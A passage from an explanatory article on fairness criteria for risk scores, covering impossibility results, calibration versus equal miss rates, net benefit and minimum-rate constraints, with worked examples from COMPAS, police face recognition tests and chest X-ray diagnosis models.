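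In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. With those base rates, a tool with equal predictive values and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for positive cases, and equal average scores across groups for negative cases. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds. The result also applies to risk estimates that people make without an algorithm.

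Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof, which also works as arithmetic. Call the distance between a positive case's score and 1 its shortfall. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so the shortfalls of the positive cases must add up to the same total as the scores of the negative cases:

p × (average shortfall of positive cases) = (1 − p) × (average score of negative cases)

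The average shortfall is nine times the average score of the negative cases in a group with a base rate of 10%, and four times in a group with a base rate of 20%. The two groups can therefore match on both averages only if both averages are zero, which requires a perfect model.

### Equal miss rates are still possible

When base rates differ, these theorems rule out equalized odds together with equal predictive values, apart from the exceptions above. Equal miss rates alone can still coexist with equal predictive values, as in the example with base rates of 10% and 20%. Chouldechova lists this combination among a developer's options. An auditor who asks only for equal miss rates is therefore not asking for something impossible, even though people often cite these theorems as proof that fairness criteria contradict one another.

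Treating equal risks equally disadvantages healthy members of the group with the higher base rate, who in the example face more than twice the risk of a false alarm. Equalizing false-positive rates instead can do more harm. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false-positive rate at the same predictive value would have raised the miss rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

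Calibrated scores can satisfy one error constraint across groups, such as requiring that the scores of positive cases fall below 1 by the same average amount in each group. Pleiss and colleagues show how to meet such a constraint when nobody can improve the model for the group it serves worse. The developer randomly picks some members of the group the model serves better and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of a group has the group's base rate on average. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates.

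They dislike their own solution because it makes the model worse for one group without improving it for the other, and because patients or defendants lose useful information at random. In one of their experiments, on predicting income, equalizing the error for high earners between men and women widened the gap in false positives. The method couldn't work with COMPAS, because matching the false-positive measure for black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving all of them the same number. In such cases, they recommend collecting more data, or finding better features, for the group with the higher error.

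Some philosophers hope to weaken calibration instead. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and the criterion is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. An auditor who adopted it would have to accept that a 30% score might not mean a 30% risk in every group.

### Unequal misses under equal treatment

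A single threshold can produce unequal miss rates even when two groups have the same base rate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, including 400 positive cases. The scores are calibrated, and the system flags everyone at 50% risk or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People below the threshold | 500 at 10% risk | 750 at 30% risk |
| People above the threshold | 500 at 70% risk | 250 at 70% risk |
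| Positive cases missed | 50 of 400 | 225 of 400 |
| Miss rate | 12.5% | 56.25% |
| False alarms | 150 of 600 | 75 of 600 |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |

The model misses more than half of the positive cases in group B and one in eight in group A. Yet the base rates are equal, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and everyone at 70% risk gets the same treatment. The miss rates differ because the groups' risks are spread differently.

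The size and even the direction of the gap depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowered it to 30% for everyone, the miss rate in B would fall to zero while the rate in A stayed at 12.5%. B would then look favoured rather than neglected, even though the scores had not changed.

Corbett-Davies and Goel build their main argument on this kind of case. Economists call the problem *infra-marginality*. Testing whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard requires comparing people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. A miss rate averages over everyone below the threshold, including people far from it, so it reflects how a group's risks are distributed as well as how the decision-maker treats people. In the example, a comparison at the margin would show no discrimination.

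Equalizing the miss rates also adds errors. One way to do it is to flag about 583 of the 750 people at 30% risk in B, which finds 175 more positive cases and adds about 408 false alarms. Another is to use the method of Pleiss and colleagues to replace the scores of half of A with 40%. The system then misses 175 more positive cases in A and raises 75 fewer false alarms. A threshold of 50% implies that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, so the two can be added together. Total errors rise from 500 to about 733 if the system flags more people in B, but only to 600 if it replaces scores in A. A developer told only to equalize miss rates with the fewest total errors would therefore choose the second option, which helps nobody in B.

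Corbett-Davies and Goel find a similar pattern in the Broward County data, using estimated risks of violent reoffending and assuming that 25% is the best threshold for detention. Equal false-positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. Courts would then detain white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it and release black defendants whose risk was too high. Since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, much of the harm from those releases would fall on black communities. Both groups could be better off under the single threshold. In a much longer version of the paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) report that formal fairness definitions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on every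 goal.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also doubt that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to improve their models. In Broward County, the AUC of the risk estimates was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the higher false-positive rate among black defendants did not come from poorer predictions. They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by giving high-risk and low-risk people a shared average score. The false-positive rates became equal when the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

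A developer could cut B's miss rate by the same trick. Suppose the 250 people at 70% and 250 of those at 30% all receive a score of 50%. The scores are still calibrated, and the system flags all 500 people. The miss rate in B drops from 56.25% to 37.5%, even though the model has become worse at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones. An auditor who sees a miss rate fall should check how false alarms and AUC changed before concluding that the model has improved.

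Treating equal risks equally can require taking people's groups into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5, so a single cut-off on those scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel would let the model use a person's sex to make the scores accurate for both women and men, as the tools in Wisconsin do.

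### What calibration leaves out

The two groups in the example could be the same people before and after a developer throws information away. If the developer deletes a test result that separates the 500 people in group A at 10% risk from 250 of those at 70%, all 750 get a score of 30%, and group A turns into group B. The number of missed cases rises from 50 to 225. The scores are still calibrated and the threshold is still the same for everyone, so the model would still pass an audit that checked only those two things.

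Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this weakness with the example of a bank that wants to turn away black applicants, so it scores everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. This resembles *redlining*, an illegal practice in American banking. An inexperienced developer can cause the same harm by unintentionally leaving out an important predictor. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore regard calibration alone as a weak guarantee and ask developers for the most accurate risk estimates they can produce.

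That requirement resolves much of their own objection to comparing miss rates. Equal treatment at the threshold is a rule for using the information a model already has, but a developer can often fix poor information about B by collecting more data on B or finding a test that works better for that group. Suppose a new test splits B's 750 people at 30% risk into 250 at 70% and 500 at 10%. B's risk distribution now matches A's, and its miss rate falls to 12.5% under the same single threshold. The system finds 175 more positive cases with 75 extra false alarms. Finding the same number by flagging people at 30% risk would produce 408 extra false alarms.

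Confirming such a problem takes causal analysis, but a large gap in miss rates is one of the few signs of it visible to outsiders. An auditor who doesn't compare miss rates has little reason to ask whether a better test for B exists.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) describes another gap in calibration. Philosophers often favour calibration within groups because it seems to guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. But each person belongs to many groups. Women who score 30% can have an average risk of 30% even though those over 70 have a risk of 50% and the younger ones a risk of 20%. Checking calibration for men and women therefore doesn't establish what the score means for a particular woman of 75.

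The scores may also be calibrated to the wrong outcome. COMPAS predicts new arrests, and biased policing can distort arrest records. Long argues that a judge who reads the score as the risk that a defendant will commit a crime is then using a miscalibrated score, even though it predicts arrests equally well for both races. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

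### Long's objection: no reason to prefer the other group

The philosopher Long argues that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, even when they look alarming. Long focuses on false-positive rates but says that analogous arguments apply to miss rates.

In Long's main example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Two of the 10 Bs in Section 1 are wrong, as are four of the 20 in Section 2. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B by mistake, compared with 40% in Section 2.

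Filbert, one of the four students in Section 2 who wrongly got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a similar student in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where the teacher would have graded him the same way and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has a complaint about unfairness between the groups. Filbert can complain that his grade is wrong, but not that the teacher treated his section unfairly.

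If a B counts as the positive result, the teacher misses two of the 10 papers that deserve a B in Section 1 and four of the 20 in Section 2. Both rates are 20%, so the example passes a test of equal miss rates, and a supporter of equal opportunity could accept Long's verdict on these numbers. The example counts against equal miss rates only if an A is the positive result, because the 10% and 40% are then the shares of deserving students whom the teacher misses.

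Even then, the argument depends on why the rates differ. If papers that deserve an A were equally easy to recognize in both sections, a teacher using one rubric would misgrade the same share of them in both. For the rates to be 10% and 40%, the A papers in Section 2 must look more like B papers to this teacher. That might be chance, or it might be because Section 2 learned a different style of argument that the rubric handles badly. In the second case, students in Section 2 do have a reason to want what Section 1 has, which is a rubric that recognizes their good work.

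Patients in group B are in a similar position. Those who have the disease are more likely to be missed than patients in group A who have it. If this is because the hospital's tests were developed on people like those in A, patients in B have good reason to prefer A's position. Long allows for part of this complaint, treating calibration as necessary but not sufficient for fairness and saying that people can object when a procedure exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. The remaining disagreement is narrow. Long would describe the fault as needless inaccuracy, while a defender of equal miss rates would add that the inaccuracy is worse when it falls on one group.

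Long also argues that requiring equal error rates can lead to absurd policies. Suppose a city uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of arrest. Black defendants have a higher false-positive rate, so equalizing the rates would mean raising the threshold for them. Fewer black people would then get the money, while white people at the same risk would still receive it. This is a good argument against applying one formula to every use of a model. It is weaker against an auditor who first works out which error harms people. When a flag brings a benefit, a false positive is someone outside the target group who gets money, and a supporter of equal opportunity would look at the people who should have got it and didn't.

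Long also discusses the phrase "equality of opportunity" itself. If a hospital knew exactly who was ill and could treat only some of them, fairness might require a lottery that gave every ill patient, and therefore every group, the same odds. But a hospital using a risk score doesn't know who is ill, so it has to decide about each person from the evidence. It can equalize the odds for the truly ill only by treating people with the same evidence differently.

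Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend the opposing principle that people who are equal in the features that justify different outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. This resembles the moral argument for equal miss rates. Long's point about evidence is strong when a doctor decides about one patient, but weaker when a developer decides which data to collect and which tests to use, because those choices set the prospects of whole groups before any patient arrives.

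### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a fair prediction.

Hedden imagines that everyone has a coin to toss once, and an algorithm predicts who will get heads. Each person's score is their coin's chance of landing heads. No algorithm could do better, and this one ignores everything else about the person. People then go into two rooms, which stand for social groups. With the numbers in the earlier table, room A would hold 500 people with 10% coins and 500 with 70% coins, and room B would hold 750 with 30% coins and 250 with 70% coins. The algorithm would predict tails for more than half of the people in room B who go on to toss heads, but it is hard to see how it has been unfair to them. By choosing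 the coins carefully, Hedden makes the algorithm violate ten of the eleven criteria even though the two rooms have equal base rates. *People are not coins* (2022) summarizes the case and explains that the algorithm satisfies only calibration.

This shows that unequal miss rates don't always mean a prediction is unfair, but it doesn't show that auditors should ignore them. Hedden accepts that violating one of the other criteria may be prima facie evidence of unfairness. Hedden is also judging only predictions, while auditors of a deployed model also have to judge the decisions people base on them.

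*People are not coins* replies that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. For detection, the important difference is that more information can improve a person's risk estimate but not a coin's known odds. A patient with a 30% risk score usually either has the disease already or doesn't, and the 30% reflects what the hospital has measured so far. A blood test or a better scan might move that patient to 5% or 90%. Hedden's example rules this out by assuming that the algorithm is already the best possible, which an auditor of a real model usually can't assume.

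Sometimes, though, a better test doesn't exist or costs too much. The hospital in the example then has to choose between missing 225 people in group B and raising 525 false alarms by flagging all 750 people at 30% risk. Neither calibration nor a requirement of equal miss rates determines which is worse, because that depends on how much harm each error does.

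## The case for weighing both errors and setting a minimum for every group

On the third view, an auditor should start by asking how the worst-served group fares and how much a miss and a false alarm each harm its members. These questions matter much more than whether the groups' rates match.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often combine the two errors in a measure called *net benefit*. It counts the positive cases a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how much less a false alarm matters than a miss. For a group of n people and a risk threshold t,

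net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) is the odds at the risk threshold t. A hospital that flags people at 25% risk or more treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, so each false alarm subtracts a third as much from net benefit as a found case adds. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

In the previous section's group B, with 250 people at 70% risk and 750 at 30%, flagging only the first 250 finds 175 cases and raises 75 false alarms. With false alarms weighted at 1/3, the net benefit is 0.175 − 0.075 × 1/3, or 0.150. Flagging everyone finds all 400 cases and raises 600 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.400 − 0.600 × 1/3, or 0.200. The hospital should therefore accept the extra false alarms. If it thought the two errors equally bad, the weight would be 1 and the net benefits would be 0.100 and −0.200, so flagging everyone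 in B would be worse than flagging nobody.

Group A has the same base rate, but 500 of its people have a 70% risk and 500 have a 10% risk. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the options compare as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only people at 70% risk | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Flag everyone | 0.200 | 0.200 |

In A, the model is useful because following it beats flagging everyone. In B, everyone is above the 25% threshold, so the hospital could do just as well by phoning everyone without the model. Judged by miss rates alone, the model would look more useful in B, because at this threshold it misses nobody there.

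Net benefit cannot exceed a group's base rate, so even a perfect model has a lower net benefit in groups where the disease is rarer. When base rates differ, an auditor learns more by comparing the model with the alternatives within each group than by comparing the groups' totals. The weight may also differ between groups. For example, a needless hospital visit costs more for someone who loses a day's pay.

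### The worst-served group and levelling down

*Worst-group performance* is a model's result for the group it serves worst. For misses, that is the highest miss rate of any group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* explains that some researchers define fairness in terms of worst-group performance and train models to improve it as much as possible.

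Suppose two groups have 100 positive cases each, and a developer can choose between three models.

| | Miss rate, A and B | Gap | Worst-group miss rate | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% and 30% | 20 points | 30% | 40 |
| Made worse for A | 30% and 30% | None | 30% | 60 |
| Made better for B | 10% and 20% | 10 points | 20% | 30 |

The only model with equal miss rates is the one that misses the most people. It misses 20 more people in A than the original model does and finds no additional people in B, so it equalizes the rates only by levelling down.

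The worst-group miss rate picks out the third model, but it doesn't distinguish the first two, since both miss 30% of cases in B. It would even rank a model that missed 29% in both groups above the original, although that model would find only one more person in B and miss 19 more in A. An auditor who uses this measure still has to look at the other groups.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the way developers enforce fairness routinely results in levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. The developer first moves the Black patients the system is least certain about from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to more needless scans. If a gap remains when moving more Black patients would cause too many false alarms, the developer can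 still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more cancers untreated without helping any Black patient.

Developers seldom set out to do this. Equal opportunity doesn't specify what the shared true-positive rate should be, so they usually pick the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Reversing the model's least confident decisions shifts a group's rate with the least loss of accuracy, since many of those decisions were wrong anyway. Both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate solution tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they are equal, perhaps at a miss rate of 20% for the groups in the table.

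Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this happen when they ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with slightly more complex models. Requiring equal true-positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, in which most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering average recall in every group. Developers often report only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell whether one group's rate rose or every group's rate fell.

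A loss for one group counts as levelling down, in their sense, only if it isn't needed to help another. The hospital with a fixed number of phone calls isn't levelling down when it moves calls from group A to group B, because the calls that A loses can go to people in B, though the trade may still be a bad one.

Levelling down can also be a deliberate tactic. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples while the state's marriage law was in dispute, and supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the move. A developer could similarly limit a model's performance for the group it serves better, to push a company to improve it for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such tactics are sometimes justified, but not in cancer screening, where finding one patient's tumour doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of a diagnosis.

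### Minimum rates

Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires every group to reach a set level on the relevant measure, such as a true-positive rate of at least 85%. Lowering the better-served group's rate doesn't help a model meet this requirement, so a developer has no reason to do it.

The developer tries many combinations of group thresholds, discards any that another combination beats on both accuracy and the lowest group's rate, and chooses among the rest. Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on census data about income, where the original model gave women far fewer positive decisions than men. As they raised the minimum, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. When they instead required equal rates, the men's rate fell.

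This demonstration used the rate of positive decisions, and a second one used the true-negative rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues report similar behaviour for true-positive rates, the measure that equal opportunity uses, but they had fewer than ten models to compare, so that evidence is weaker. For a given degree of equality, levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than requiring equal rates does, because the developer has to reverse decisions the model was more confident about. In screening, that means more false alarms for the group the model serves badly, and the researchers want health services to pay for the extra follow-up.

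### Face recognition and the choice of error

A minimum is useful only if it applies to the error that does the harm. Live face recognition compares people walking past a police camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A positive case is someone on the watchlist. A miss lets that person walk on, and any harm usually falls on a possible victim. A false alert can lead officers to stop an innocent person.

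Searches of stored photographs carry a similar risk. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

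In some uses of face recognition, a missed match can be more dangerous than a false one. Some police watchlists include missing people at risk of harm, who need the system to find them. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of face recognition used to check whether people are complying with their visa conditions. If the system fails to recognize someone, that person can appear to have breached the conditions and be deported.

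Official British tests report both errors by group. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, searched about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers, both with and without the volunteers' own pictures in the database. The table gives the results at two thresholds.

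| | Miss rate at 0.80 | False-match rate at 0.80 | Miss rate at 0.90 | False-match rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| White | 1.3% | 0.04% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Black | 0.8% | 5.5% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Black women | 0.6% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Black men | 1.1% | 0.4% | 17.0% | 0% |

At the lower threshold, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a false match about one time in ten, while a search for a white person almost never did. An auditor who checked only for equal miss rates would have found almost nothing wrong. At the higher threshold, the false matches disappeared, but a gap in miss rates appeared.

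A false match in this kind of search harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect, rather than the person police are trying to identify. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the two usually, but not always, belong to the same demographic group.

The laboratory's most recent test of a live system is *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). It used video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, the miss rate was 9% for both Black and white women, but the false-alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white women. All 21 false alerts in the test came from just ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, although the differences between groups were statistically significant.

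To judge whether such differences matter, the National Physical Laboratory used something close to a minimum rate. British police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, and the laboratory applied this limit to the worst-off group. With a watchlist of 18,000, it expected one false alert per 1,900 passers-by overall, which is within the limit, but about one per 375 among Black women, which is not. The average would have hidden the failure. (At a threshold of 55 it found no significant differences, but by then only three people had triggered false alerts, too few to reveal a gap.)

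The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Its *FRTE Demographics* page summarizes how both error rates vary by age, sex and race. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted in the September 2026 results.

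Better software can remove much of the conflict between the two errors. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm chosen for a new national matching service made no errors of either kind, for any group, over a wide range of thresholds. But the photographs were mostly of good quality, and police often have worse ones.

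### Weighing the errors in Essex

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force chose a threshold of 55 for its live system. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised that the 1.7% gain in identifications from lowering it to 51 was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

Those percentages are hard to compare because the first applies to people on the watchlist and the second to everyone else. In a crowd of 10,000 that includes 10 people on the watchlist, the lower threshold would produce 0.17 more correct identifications and about 23 more false alerts. However, the second percentage appears to come from the test watchlist of 180,000 faces. With 1,800 faces, the extra false alerts would fall to about 0.23, and the lower threshold would look much better. Net benefit avoids the comparison problem because it divides both counts by the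 same number of people.

Essex Police paused its deployments after researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the system identified Black men on the watchlist more reliably than any other group. A suspect benefits from a miss, so the group with the fewest misses has reason to complain. Setting a minimum true-positive rate for every group would not address that complaint.

### The reply from supporters of equal opportunity

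A minimum can still allow a large gap between groups. If no group's miss rate may exceed 30%, a model that misses 1% of cases in A and 30% in B passes, and the developer has no further reason to improve it for B. Similarly, in the Corsight test with a watchlist of 1,800, the expected false-alert rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700, and the National Physical Laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 50, even though white women had triggered no false alerts.

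Whoever sets the minimum may not be harmed by the errors. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An independent body might choose better. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes one with powers to enforce standards on police use of the technology.

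Under equal opportunity, the benchmark for one group is the model's miss rate in another. If the model misses 10% of cases in A and 30% in B, the gap is a good reason to ask why. But the disease may be harder to detect in B with any existing test, in which case A's miss rate is the wrong target for B.

Supporters can also fairly say that their criterion does not require levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a hospital can satisfy equal opportunity by finding more cases in the worse-served group. They also consider the criterion a helpful warning sign, and object mainly to developers using it to decide which model to deploy. A supporter could answer much of that objection by adding a rule that no group's miss rate may rise unless the increase is needed to lower another group's.

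The two sides would still disagree when levelling up does more harm than good. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, lowering B's miss rate to match A's finds 15 more people but raises 114 more false alarms, or 7.6 for each person found. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the added false alarms outweigh the benefit. Someone who favours minimum rates would lower B's miss rate as far as the harms justify and leave A alone. A supporter of equal opportunity would have to tolerate the remaining gap while the developer looks for a better test for B, or keep the model out of use until there is one.

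## Evidence from medical models

Much of the medical evidence comes from chest X-rays, because three American hospitals have released large collections of them with patients' age and sex. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used these collections to test whether models that diagnose well on average satisfy equal opportunity.

The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on each of the three collections and on all three combined. The paper refers to "deployed" classifiers in one place, but these were research models.

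| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| NIH | National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Each network gives an image a separate score for each label, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. For each label, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score and applied it to every patient. The networks' average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the best published results.

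True-positive rates varied much more between groups. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, averaged over all labels. Only MIMIC-CXR included data on race and insurance.

| | All three together | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 19.0 |
| Age | 21.5 | 27.0 | 24.5 | 41.3 |
| Race | | | 22.6 | |
| Insurance | | | 10.0 | |

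For pneumonia, the true-positive rate differed by 44 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. Hispanic patients were below the median racial group's rate for 9 of 13 conditions, more often than any other group. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were below the median insurance group's rate for 10 of the 13.

The evidence of a consistent disadvantage for women is weaker than the paper suggests. The network detected a smaller share of women's cases than men's for 10 of 13 conditions in MIMIC-CXR, but for only 7 of 13 in CheXpert, 8 of 14 in the NIH collection and 4 of 7 in the combined data. The last three results are close to the even split expected by chance. Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest detection rates among six racial groups more than the gap between two sexes, especially when one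 group, Native Americans, makes up 0.29% of the patients.

*CheXclusion* found little evidence that a network does worse on groups with fewer examples. A group's share of the patients with a condition was significantly correlated with its true-positive rate in only 6 of 33 comparisons. In the NIH data, women made up 45% of the patients with each of three conditions, but their true-positive rate was 15.5 points lower than men's for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), 7.9 points lower for nodules and 4.7 points higher for a collapsed lung. Training on all three collections gave the smallest gaps by sex and age, but that network covered only eight labels, so its gaps are not directly comparable with the others.

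### When "no finding" is the positive result

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the same collections to examine how often a model classifies an ill patient as healthy. It focused on the label "no finding", which applies when an image shows none of the listed diseases.

This label reverses the usual names of the errors, because a healthy patient is now the positive case.

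| | Model predicts a disease | Model predicts "no finding" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patient called healthy | False negative | False positive |
| Healthy patient called ill | False positive | False negative |

When software treats "no finding" as the positive class, missed illness appears in the *false-positive* rate. Suppose a hospital has 60 ill patients and 40 healthy ones, and the model gives "no finding" to 12 of the ill and 30 of the healthy. The software will report a false-negative rate of 25%, because the model failed to clear 10 of the 40 healthy patients. The miss rate for illness is the false-positive rate, 12 out of 60, or 20%. An auditor who compared groups by false-negative rate would be comparing false alarms. The largest age gap that *CheXclusion* found in CheXpert, 60.4 points, was for "no finding", so it measures a difference in how often the network recognized healthy people,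 not in how often it found illness.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define the underdiagnosis rate as the share of ill patients whom a model labels "no finding". They used a single threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize F1. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

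CheXpert and the combined data also had higher underdiagnosis rates for women and younger patients, but the NIH data did not. In the NIH data, the most underdiagnosed patients were men and people over 80. The researchers point to the small number of patients over 80 and the hospital's practice of admitting only people with an illness its doctors are studying. The NIH data also came from different labelling software. An auditor therefore can't assume that the worst-served groups at one hospital will be the same at another.

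The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (healthy patients labeled as ill). If the model were simply worse at reading these patients' X-rays, both errors should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model selectively underdiagnosed groups that doctors already underdiagnose.

A measure based on predictive value reversed the ranking of some groups. Among patients with a "no finding" result, women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger patients less likely than older ones. The result was therefore more reliable for younger patients, even though younger patients who were ill were more likely than older ones to receive it wrongly. This happened because a far smaller share of the younger patients were ill, and it is an example of the conflict between measures that Chouldechova described.

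### The dispute over the data

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not distinguish bias in the models from bias in the data. They did not suggest that the models were fair.

Bernhardt and colleagues object partly to the single threshold. They expect it to produce unequal error rates when a label is much more common in some groups than in others, even if a given sign of disease means the same thing in every group. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40.

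A model that can tell from an X-ray that a patient is young will learn that young patients are more often healthy, and will give them lower risk scores. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the model will then miss a larger share of ill patients among the young than among older patients, and falsely flag a smaller share of healthy ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. It is evidence against random error, but a well-calibrated model with a single threshold could also produce it.

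Someone who wants equal treatment for equal risks could accept that result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already said they want equal underdiagnosis rates even where a disease is rarer in one group, because the patients the model misses are disadvantaged whatever the statistical reason.

Bernhardt and colleagues also argue that the test may be unreliable because the training and test images come from the same records. Suppose doctors overlooked the illness of 20 out of 100 ill patients in one group. A model that copied the doctors would miss the same 20, but its answers would count as correct because the records list those patients as healthy. A better model that found all 100 would appear to raise 20 false alarms. Hospitals can correct for differences in age or disease rates by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, but the only remedy for this kind of mislabelling may be for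 experts to relabel the images.

Such mislabelling makes the gap seriously difficult to measure but doesn't account for it. In the example, the better model appears to *over*diagnose the neglected group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in such groups, so mislabelling probably hid part of the gap rather than creating it.

Ordinary labelling errors add further uncertainty. When CheXpert's creators compared the software's "no finding" labels with those of radiologists, the F1 score was only 0.76. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports further evidence of widespread label errors in chest X-ray databases. It also investigates whether models might do worse on women because breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in the image. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu raise another objection to the underdiagnosis study in *Confounding factors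 need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022).

The original researchers replied in the same journal. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in the magazine *The Pathologist*, that they accepted several of the points about disease rates, biased training data and the labelling software. They still maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must deal with before using such models in clinics.

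Two of the objectors later helped run a test that removed some of the differences they had complained about. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) resampled CheXpert's test images to correct for differences between groups in age, race and disease rates. They built three disease detectors on a proprietary *foundation model*, a general-purpose network that other developers adapt to particular tasks, and set each detector's threshold so that its overall false-positive rate was 20%.

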